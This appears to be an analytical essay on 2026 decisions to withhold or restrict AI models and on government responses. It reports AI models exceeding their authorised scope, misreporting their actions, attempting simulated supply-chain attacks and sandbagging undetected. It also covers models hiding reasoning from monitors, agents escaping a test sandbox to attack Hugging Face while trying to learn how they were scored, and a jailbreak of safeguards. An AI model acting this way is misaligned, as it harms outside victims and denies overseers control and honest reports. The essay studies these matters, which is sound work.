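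By November the company was selling such abilities more widely. It released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations that work in those fields can apply for Mythos. This arrangement lets a company restrict a dangerous capability without losing most of its customers, but only if the safeguards work. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

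### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which is based on a Wall Street Journal report, the company had planned to release the model in October and might have announced it at a developer conference on 29 September. OpenAI expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

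Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, these tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and reported the actions it had taken. Gangwar reports that the model used outside tools and services without asking permission and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done. Ha (2026), in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns*, reported that OpenAI told CTV News the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain publicly explained the decision to scrap the launch, but it is unclear whether she made it.

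So the model failed because of its behaviour rather than its capabilities. A capability threshold could hardly have stopped it, because GPT-6 Astra was already at the Critical level and on sale.

There is a strong case that the tests caused OpenAI's decision. People who could stop the launch received the results before the decision, OpenAI cited the results immediately, and it gave up a planned launch. Few of the military or voting cases meet all of these conditions.

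There are rival explanations for OpenAI's decision, though. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) found that organisations often abandon AI systems for reasons that have little to do with ethics, such as weak performance, cost and lack of customer demand. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI also had fairly little to lose by cancelling, since GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old and the company had released two smaller GPT-6 models the week before. It was also under unusual scrutiny because its agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

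These explanations make the decision easier to understand, but the tests still mattered because OpenAI needed them to learn that the model was worse. Nixon's officials similarly needed analysis to see that germ weapons did little for the United States. The explanations also suggest that OpenAI might find it harder to cancel a model that behaved perfectly for its customers and was dangerous only to other people.

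### What British testers found in GPT-6 Astra

On the day of the cancellation, the UK government's AI Security Institute published troubling results for the model that OpenAI was already selling. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, tested whether the model would attack outsiders to solve a hacking exercise. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that the victim uses.

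The researchers used AI models to write 100 scenarios and to simulate the computers, websites and people involved, so no real ones could be harmed. In most scenarios, GPT-6 Astra began with a record of many failed attempts and found that it seemed to have been given internet access by accident. Its instructions listed the parts of a private network it was allowed to attack, and the list did not include the internet.

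In a typical bad run, the model noticed that its target used a piece of open-source software. It wrote malicious code, created a false identity and asked the software's maintainer to accept the code, sometimes after building trust with harmless contributions. GPT-6 Astra attempted this kind of attack in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Some runs ended early because the model could not pass a simulated human-verification test, so a longer experiment might have produced higher rates.

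The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios that had provoked the most misbehaviour in early testing. GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of the runs. The same automatic reply always told it to proceed using its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automatic. When the researchers added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope, the most severe attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

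The main weakness of the study is that the model often noticed that it was in a simulation, and may have attacked partly because it thought nobody would be hurt. Souly and colleagues accept this, and can't say how much of the increase since GPT-5.6 Sol it explains. They reply that the model also attacked targets it had described as probably real, and that some of its evidence for a simulation was false. In one case it miscounted a 64-character code as 63 characters and called it fake. They also note that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets were real. This shows that the model didn't follow instructions, but not how often it would attack a real company. The researchers had also switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of this behaviour.

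OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's results and the British study's conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI mostly reported that Astra respected explicit restrictions, and in the British study an explicit restriction removed most of the attacks. The attacks occurred mainly when the instructions left room for interpretation, as people's instructions usually do.

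OpenAI's perfect score on the bait test is harder to rely on. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how the test related to the model's training and to the Hugging Face break-in. The company added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable. If a company trains a model to avoid one well-known failure, a good result on a test for that failure may not carry over to other failures. Fazl Barez of Oxford University raised this problem after the cancellation, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, and asked for evidence that improvements hold beyond the tests where a fault first appeared.

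OpenAI also had some warning before it released GPT-6 Astra. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute ran its tests before the public release and that the system card includes results from an early version of the tests. That version was less realistic, which gave OpenAI some reason to discount the results. There is no evidence that the final results, published on 28 September, led to the cancellation of the next model.

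The contrast between the two models suggests that OpenAI was judging each model against the one before it. Its tests had shown that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than its predecessor, and they showed that GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse. This standard is practical because nobody has to agree on how much misbehaviour is acceptable. But if the last release sometimes attacked outsiders, a new model can pass by doing so slightly less often. The shuttle programme's standards slipped in a similar way, as each safe landing made the latest damage look normal.

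### Seven weeks later

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, so its customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer than planned for a better Astra. OpenAI also kept using the number 6.1, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a safety report for a GPT-6.1 Terra.

It is doubtful that OpenAI had fixed the problems. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) relays OpenAI's finding that the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests, and it was the first model OpenAI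 had released at its High threshold for AI self-improvement.

One innocent explanation is that the fault may have been much smaller than in GPT-6.1 Astra. Another is that OpenAI may have trusted its monitoring to catch the consequences. Outsiders can't check this without the cancelled model's scores, which OpenAI does not appear to have published. Meanwhile, the models' abilities kept growing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The institute had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start.

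OpenAI abandoned one model but only briefly delayed a more capable Astra model. A short delay can be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix the problems that the tests found. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of staying within scope, which is consistent with a fix. Its results on honest reporting suggest that the problem there partly remained.

### Did the threshold commitments hold?

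Companies have generally added the safeguards that their policies called for, but they have also rewritten the policies as their models approached the thresholds.

OpenAI's 2023 policy allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. In February 2025 the company said its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Two months later it replaced the rule with a promise to reduce severe risks "sufficiently", and allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections. OpenAI later treated GPT-5.6 as High in both cybersecurity and biology and released it with safeguards, as the new policy permits.

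The 2025 policy also called for halting development of any Critical model until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and paused some of its training for two weeks, but it gave the Hugging Face break-in, not the Critical threshold, as the reason for the pause. It is therefore hard to say whether the commitment would have stopped the work without the break-in.

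Anthropic also changed its rules shortly before introducing new models. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard the model had to meet, so that the standard no longer covered some employees with access to the systems that process the weights. It made a much larger change in February 2026, six weeks before announcing Mythos Preview. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to pause training if it could not make a model safe enough. The new version no longer committed Anthropic to pausing on its own. Instead, the company promised to publish regular risk reports and safety goals, and to consider delaying development if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

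Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones might set the pace. The second was that tests had been less decisive than it expected, because a model could come close to a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether it had crossed it. The trial of Opus 4 makes the second reason convincing, but the first was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

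Relaxing a rule can be reasonable. The National Institutes of Health relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA because the work turned out to be safer than scientists had feared. The AI companies relaxed theirs while their models were becoming more dangerous, so they are less likely to have done it because they understood the risk better.

| Decision | Reason for restraint | Did a published threshold require it? |
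|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 delayed, 2019 | Fear of fake news and spam | No, there was none |
| Claude Opus 4 safeguarded, 2025 | Possible help with weapons | Yes |
| Claude Mythos Preview restricted, 2026 | Hacking ability | No |
| GPT-6 Astra safeguarded, 2026 | Hacking ability | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled, 2026 | Overstepping and misreporting | No |
| Anthropic's next training run delayed, 2026 | Unfinished work on security and alignment | No |

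In these cases, published thresholds led only to safeguards. Companies chose stronger restraint voluntarily, and could have gone ahead without breaking a published promise. The policies containing the thresholds may still have helped indirectly, because they require the testing that reveals problems. OpenAI had also tightened its internal alignment thresholds after the Hugging Face break-in, and one of those thresholds may have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

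### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would postpone pretraining its next model for at least six weeks, until January, while it improved security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay.

The decision therefore did not follow from a single demonstration. Amodei had been moving towards it for months. In September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that he had become convinced companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because progress had sped up so much since the summer. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the release of a finished model, but the pause in general releases was a separate decision. That pause is the better example of evidence leading to restraint, since Anthropic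 had found a specific weakness in its classifiers. It had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6% of the delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its rivals did not stop. But the estimate measures only how much later the danger arrives. The delay could have a much larger benefit if Anthropic uses it to prevent the theft of a model or to find a serious fault in its training.

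Some employees at both companies apparently think much more is necessary. On 24 November Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models (summarised in Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified*, 2026). The sources said the unreleased models were far stronger than anything on sale and sometimes hid how they had reached an answer or gave misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models, and some worried that managers would put profit first.

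The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than others to talk to reporters. If the sources are right, though, the companies have been withholding more than the public knew. Keeping a model from customers would remove only part of the danger, because a model that its own developers struggle to control could do harm inside the company.

### Can companies judge their own models?

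Academics quoted by the Science Media Centre mostly welcomed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, but several objected to leaving such decisions to a company. Barez wanted independent oversight, and Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

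Letting a company grade its own models is a serious problem even when the company is honest. OpenAI chose the tests for GPT-6 Astra, decided what counted as passing and explained the result, but the British testers reached a more worrying conclusion about the model. Anthropic has responded to this problem by giving outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, much the same access to its models as its own employees have. They should find more than outsiders who get a few days with a model before launch. But unlike the engineer Robert Peurifoy, who refused to sign off new nuclear weapons that lacked safety devices, they can't stop a release.

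In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown. The leading company has the most to gain if everyone slows together. Amodei now wants a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the pace of development. According to Johnson, he suggested that a federal centre could decide when a pause is necessary. He prefers pauses in training to limits on computing power, because a company would have a reason to make its model safe if it could then resume training.

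Companies may also withhold models partly for publicity. Critics accused OpenAI of this over GPT-2, and a company that calls its model too good at hacking to release is also telling customers how capable it is. Amodei openly treats reputation as part of his strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that responsible practices attract job candidates, and that other companies copy these practices when they lose candidates to Anthropic. The suspicion fits Mythos Preview better than GPT-6.1 Astra, since few customers would be impressed to hear that a model had exceeded its instructions and concealed what it did. Mixed motives also matter less than they seem to, because restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders time to fix flaws whatever Anthropic's reasons were. However, a company that acts for its reputation will be less careful where nobody is watching.

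Rivals can undo the effect of withholding a model by releasing similar ones. The students who copied GPT-2 published their version just over six months after OpenAI announced the original. OpenAI released a model at its own Critical threshold about five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. The risk of rival releases is a stronger argument against withholding a model permanently than against delaying it, because software companies can use even a few months to repair the flaws that a new model can find. The argument is also weaker when the danger is that the model itself misbehaves, since a rival's release of a reliable model would not make it any safer for OpenAI to release one that oversteps its instructions.

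The hardest objection to answer is that tests may miss the danger. OpenAI's safety overview says that GPT-6 Astra, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. OpenAI's other tests suggested that the model was less likely than its predecessor to break safety rules without being told to. But if a model did hide an ability, the company might wrongly place it below a threshold and never add the safeguards that threshold requires.

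Models also increasingly detect when they are being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra had. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or worse if it treats the victims as imaginary. Mowshowitz argues that evaluations will become more misleading as models improve, and that a new model with the same alignment scores as the last one is therefore probably less aligned. He is right that an unchanged score is weak reassurance, but his conclusion is too confident because test designers are improving too. Souly and colleagues, for example, made their own simulations considerably more realistic. Monitoring a model in ordinary use avoids some of this problem, but by then the company has already released it.

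## Demonstrations and incidents that brought AI dangers to governments

Governments might respond more readily to evidence of danger than AI companies, which may lose sales if they act on a bad test result. Since 2022 scientists and campaigners have shown officials how AI could help people make weapons and how it could deceive them. Officials mostly responded with meetings, research money and reporting rules. The main exception came in June 2026, when a report by Amazon's researchers led the US government to restrict two models that Anthropic had just released.

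### The drug-discovery paper

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. The company's scientists had never considered the question. As an exercise, they had their software look for poisons instead of medicines, and within hours it proposed thousands of toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. These were only computer predictions. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) published the result in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* but withheld the details of their method.

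*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by the company's chief executive, Ekins, lists contact with White House science and security staff in March 2022, the month the paper appeared. That June he addressed the Australia Group, whose member states coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency invited him to present, the FBI telephoned him, and in 2023 he went to Brazil for a State Department-sponsored programme.

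In the slides, Ekins also mentions policy documents, but no government restriction on the software. Officials had little to restrict, since the company's program resembled open-source ones that were already easy to get. Ekins suggested that developers use waiting lists and controlled access, which left the decision to them. He still asks in the slides whether the work should have been done at all.

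### Test tubes at the White House

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, carried a small box into a White House office building to brief officials on AI and biological weapons. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described the briefing, and Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, say the briefing sent a powerful message to security officials.

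The test tubes made the danger easy to grasp, but they did not prove that a novice would have managed the assembly. Casagrande acknowledged this in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), which he gave to senators that December. His team had asked leading models several dozen questions, each at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they got almost every question right some of the time. Older versions had done much worse, so he expected newer ones to do better.

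He also described a small trial with the RAND Corporation in which teams planned a biological attack on paper. Teams with a chatbot planned the operational side significantly better than teams with only the internet, but the two groups showed no significant difference on the scientific side. Casagrande told the senators that nobody had yet run an experiment large enough to establish how much the models would help an attacker.

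The briefing reportedly influenced the executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the order treated biological risk as a major concern, with provisions on testing models, reporting to the government and screening orders for synthetic DNA. This fits what Casagrande had told officials, but it is weak evidence that he changed their minds, because Hersman and Nelson do not give the month of the briefing and biosecurity experts had been asking for DNA screening for years.

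The order required developers of the most powerful models to test them and share the results with the government before release. It did not give the government the power to block a release. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and three days later issued an order that effectively ended the testing requirements, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

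Much of the attention to biology disappeared with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the White House's team of biosecurity specialists shrank, and that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. In July 2026 the administration ended federal funding for certain high-risk biological research, but it addressed AI's role in such research only by promising a group to monitor developments, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was also a presidential decision, but a treaty followed within three years and made it harder to reverse.

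### Briefing legislators

Legislators have had many briefings and a few live demonstrations. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing by playing a recording in which a computer-generated imitation of his voice read remarks written by ChatGPT. That September he and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a licence to develop the most powerful models. Congress did not adopt the proposal. Blumenthal had arranged the demonstration himself, so it is weak evidence of whether demonstrations persuade sceptics.

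Casagrande wrote his statement for one of nine closed forums on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in the autumn of 2023. More than 60 senators attended the first, and over 150 experts took part in the series. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a plan that called for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research but left most questions about safety rules to Senate committees.

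At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, presented a simulation in which GPT-4 traded shares on inside information and then lied about it. The governments present signed a declaration on AI risks on the first day, but they had negotiated the text beforehand, so the demonstration can't have influenced it much. Several companies also agreed to let governments test their models before release, but didn't give governments a veto.

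The British campaign group ControlAI reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies since late 2024. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. That is a lot of support for a small group to win in about a year. But politicians risk little by signing a statement, those who accept a meeting are probably easier to persuade, and ordinary members of parliament can't delay a model's release.

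### How Mythos changed American policy

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had more effect than any of these briefings, perhaps because the model had found flaws in real software. A White House briefing on the latest models helped alarm Vice President Vance, according to a news story reposted by SarkariForms. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that later that month the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 organisations to about 120.

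Officials gave security as one reason for objecting to wider access. They also thought that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. More than 150 organisations had access by mid-June, so any delay the objection caused lasted only weeks.

The administration then moved towards testing, though not steadily. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had agreed with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. That month Trump postponed an executive order on AI just after several technology executives had spoken to him. Axios' *AI+ Government* quotes him as saying he did so because he "didn't want to do anything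 to get in the way" of the American lead over China.

He signed an order on 2 June, after what the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) calls a lot of "flip-flopping". David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, stressed that the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

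### Amazon's report and the June order

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a safeguarded model for the general public, and Claude Mythos 5, which went to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials, according to *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026).

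At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models unprecedented. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish it.

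There is good evidence that Amazon's report caused the order. The report reached officials the day before they acted, and Sacks publicly gave the jailbreak as the reason. He said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

Two other factors may have contributed. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, though Sacks denied a connection. Semafor, which Nolan cites, reported that officials suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the same technique, but it could not say what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

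It is much more doubtful whether the report justified the order. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique revealed only minor, known flaws, and that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases in the industry. It later repeated the work with other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

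Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but comparison with other models is the right test, because a gap in the safeguards is dangerous only if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. In the government's favour, officials could not have known on the first evening how far the technique reached. A few days' pause would have let them find out, but the suspension lasted until 1 July.

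To get its models back, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stopped more harmless requests. It promised the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The government had therefore withdrawn a model and set conditions for its return without a published threshold or a law designed for the purpose.

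That may make later demonstrations less welcome. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order, saying it had taken the best tools away from defenders. A legal expert quoted anonymously in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) asked why a developer would cooperate with government testing if a result it thought wrong could have such consequences. Anthropic supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, provided the process is transparent and relies on technical facts.

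### Britain, Europe and China

Other governments have done less to hold back models over dangerous capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release but cannot block them. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, though the Commission does not appear to have used this power against a dangerous capability.

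Italy's privacy regulator stopped ChatGPT for about four weeks in the spring of 2023. It acted shortly after a fault exposed some users' data, and let the service resume when OpenAI added privacy information and age checks. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but its rules deal largely with political and other forbidden content, and they did not come from a demonstration of what a model could do.

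### Two break-ins

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in July 2026 when they escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) summarises. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

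A ban on releasing dangerous models would not have prevented most of this activity. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Redwood Research, which had a staff member on the investigation, estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

In June an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was planning tighter controls on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

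In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its existing powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could change how it designs its models, so the inquiry may yet lead to some restraint.

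California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of being a public nuisance, the legal term for interfering with rights that a community shares. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major laboratory has identified.

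According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had published only 27. If that is right, legal powers got more information out of the company than voluntary disclosure had. Bonta also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be:

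80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That amount would be trivial for OpenAI. A judge could reach a much larger figure by, for example, counting one violation for each customer misled. The binding orders Bonta requested could matter more, because they might force OpenAI to change how it tests its agents.

### Do real incidents persuade better?

| What officials learned of | Time to a government response | Response | Held back a model? |
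|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery paper, 2022 | Weeks | Meetings and talks | No |
| Casagrande's briefing, 2023 | Months at most, if linked | Testing and reporting rules, later revoked | No |
| Amazon's report, 2026 | About a day | Export controls, then conditions | Yes, for 19 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | Up to two months for an investigation, four for a lawsuit | Subpoenas and a lawsuit | Not so far |
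| Medicare breach, 2026 | Three months before the government knew | Plans for tighter controls | Not so far |

Incidents are likely to persuade officials when demonstrations do not. People who stage a demonstration choose what to show, so critics can call it contrived, as they could the British simulations of GPT-6 Astra, but nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An incident also gives regulators and courts a victim and a company to question. Older technologies show the same pattern. The Goldsboro crash, for example, was much quicker to change which nuclear bombs were deployed than Sandia's burned circuit boards were.

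But waiting for an incident means accepting whatever harm it does. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, two months before the break-in. The damage from the break-in was limited, but the damage from a pandemic would not be. A government also can't respond to an incident it hasn't heard about, as Australia found.

The response may also address the wrong problem, as when mad cow disease hardened European opinion against genetically modified crops. A law requiring tests before release would have missed the prototype that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face incident, even though such a law would have seemed a natural response. California's suit is better targeted because it concerns how OpenAI develops and tests its models. But it rests partly on consumer law, so much of the argument may be about what OpenAI told its customers.

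The fastest and strictest government response in 2026 followed a demonstration, so incidents are not always more persuasive. Amazon's report had advantages that Casagrande's test tubes lacked. It concerned one named product that was already on sale, and officials had a legal tool they could use the same day. Although Amazon develops its own models, it was also a major investor in Anthropic, so officials had little reason to suspect it of wanting to hurt the company. Because of Mythos Preview, the administration had also come to see such models as a threat over the previous two months. The incidents had a greater effect on OpenAI, which paused some of its training, than on any government.

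### Does showing a capability make others want it?

Warnings can draw interest to the capabilities they warn about, as the al-Qaeda memo on biological weapons suggests. After the drug-discovery paper, companies and American government organisations approached Ekins with ideas for collaboration and business. Ekins does not say in his slides what they wanted, and many may have wanted help with defence.

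The same effect is clearer with Mythos Preview. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labelled Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Yet on 17 April, within weeks of the announcement, Amodei was at the White House while the administration sought wider access to the model for itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month, the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence, was using the model. The administration was also considering an order to bring Anthropic back into federal use, while it opposed giving the model to more companies. Officials who believed the evidence of danger evidently wanted both the capability and limits on who else had it.

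It is harder to show that competitors reacted. GPT-6 Astra came out within months of Mythos Preview, but a model released in September was probably well under way in April. Companies were already racing to build better programming models, which get better at hacking as they improve, and OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills for years.

It is also unclear how much the best-known earlier example influenced a government. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the world's top Go player in China, and two months later the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". But Chinese scientists had started work on the plan before the match, so AlphaGo may have only increased enthusiasm that officials already had.

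Foreign politicians responded more strongly to the withdrawal of Fable 5 than to anything the model could do. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that when other people control infrastructure, they can unplug it. The British MP Tom Tugendhat criticised his country for putting safety ahead of building its own competitive AI. The American order held the model back for less than three weeks, and if governments act on these arguments, it will also have given several countries a reason to build more models.
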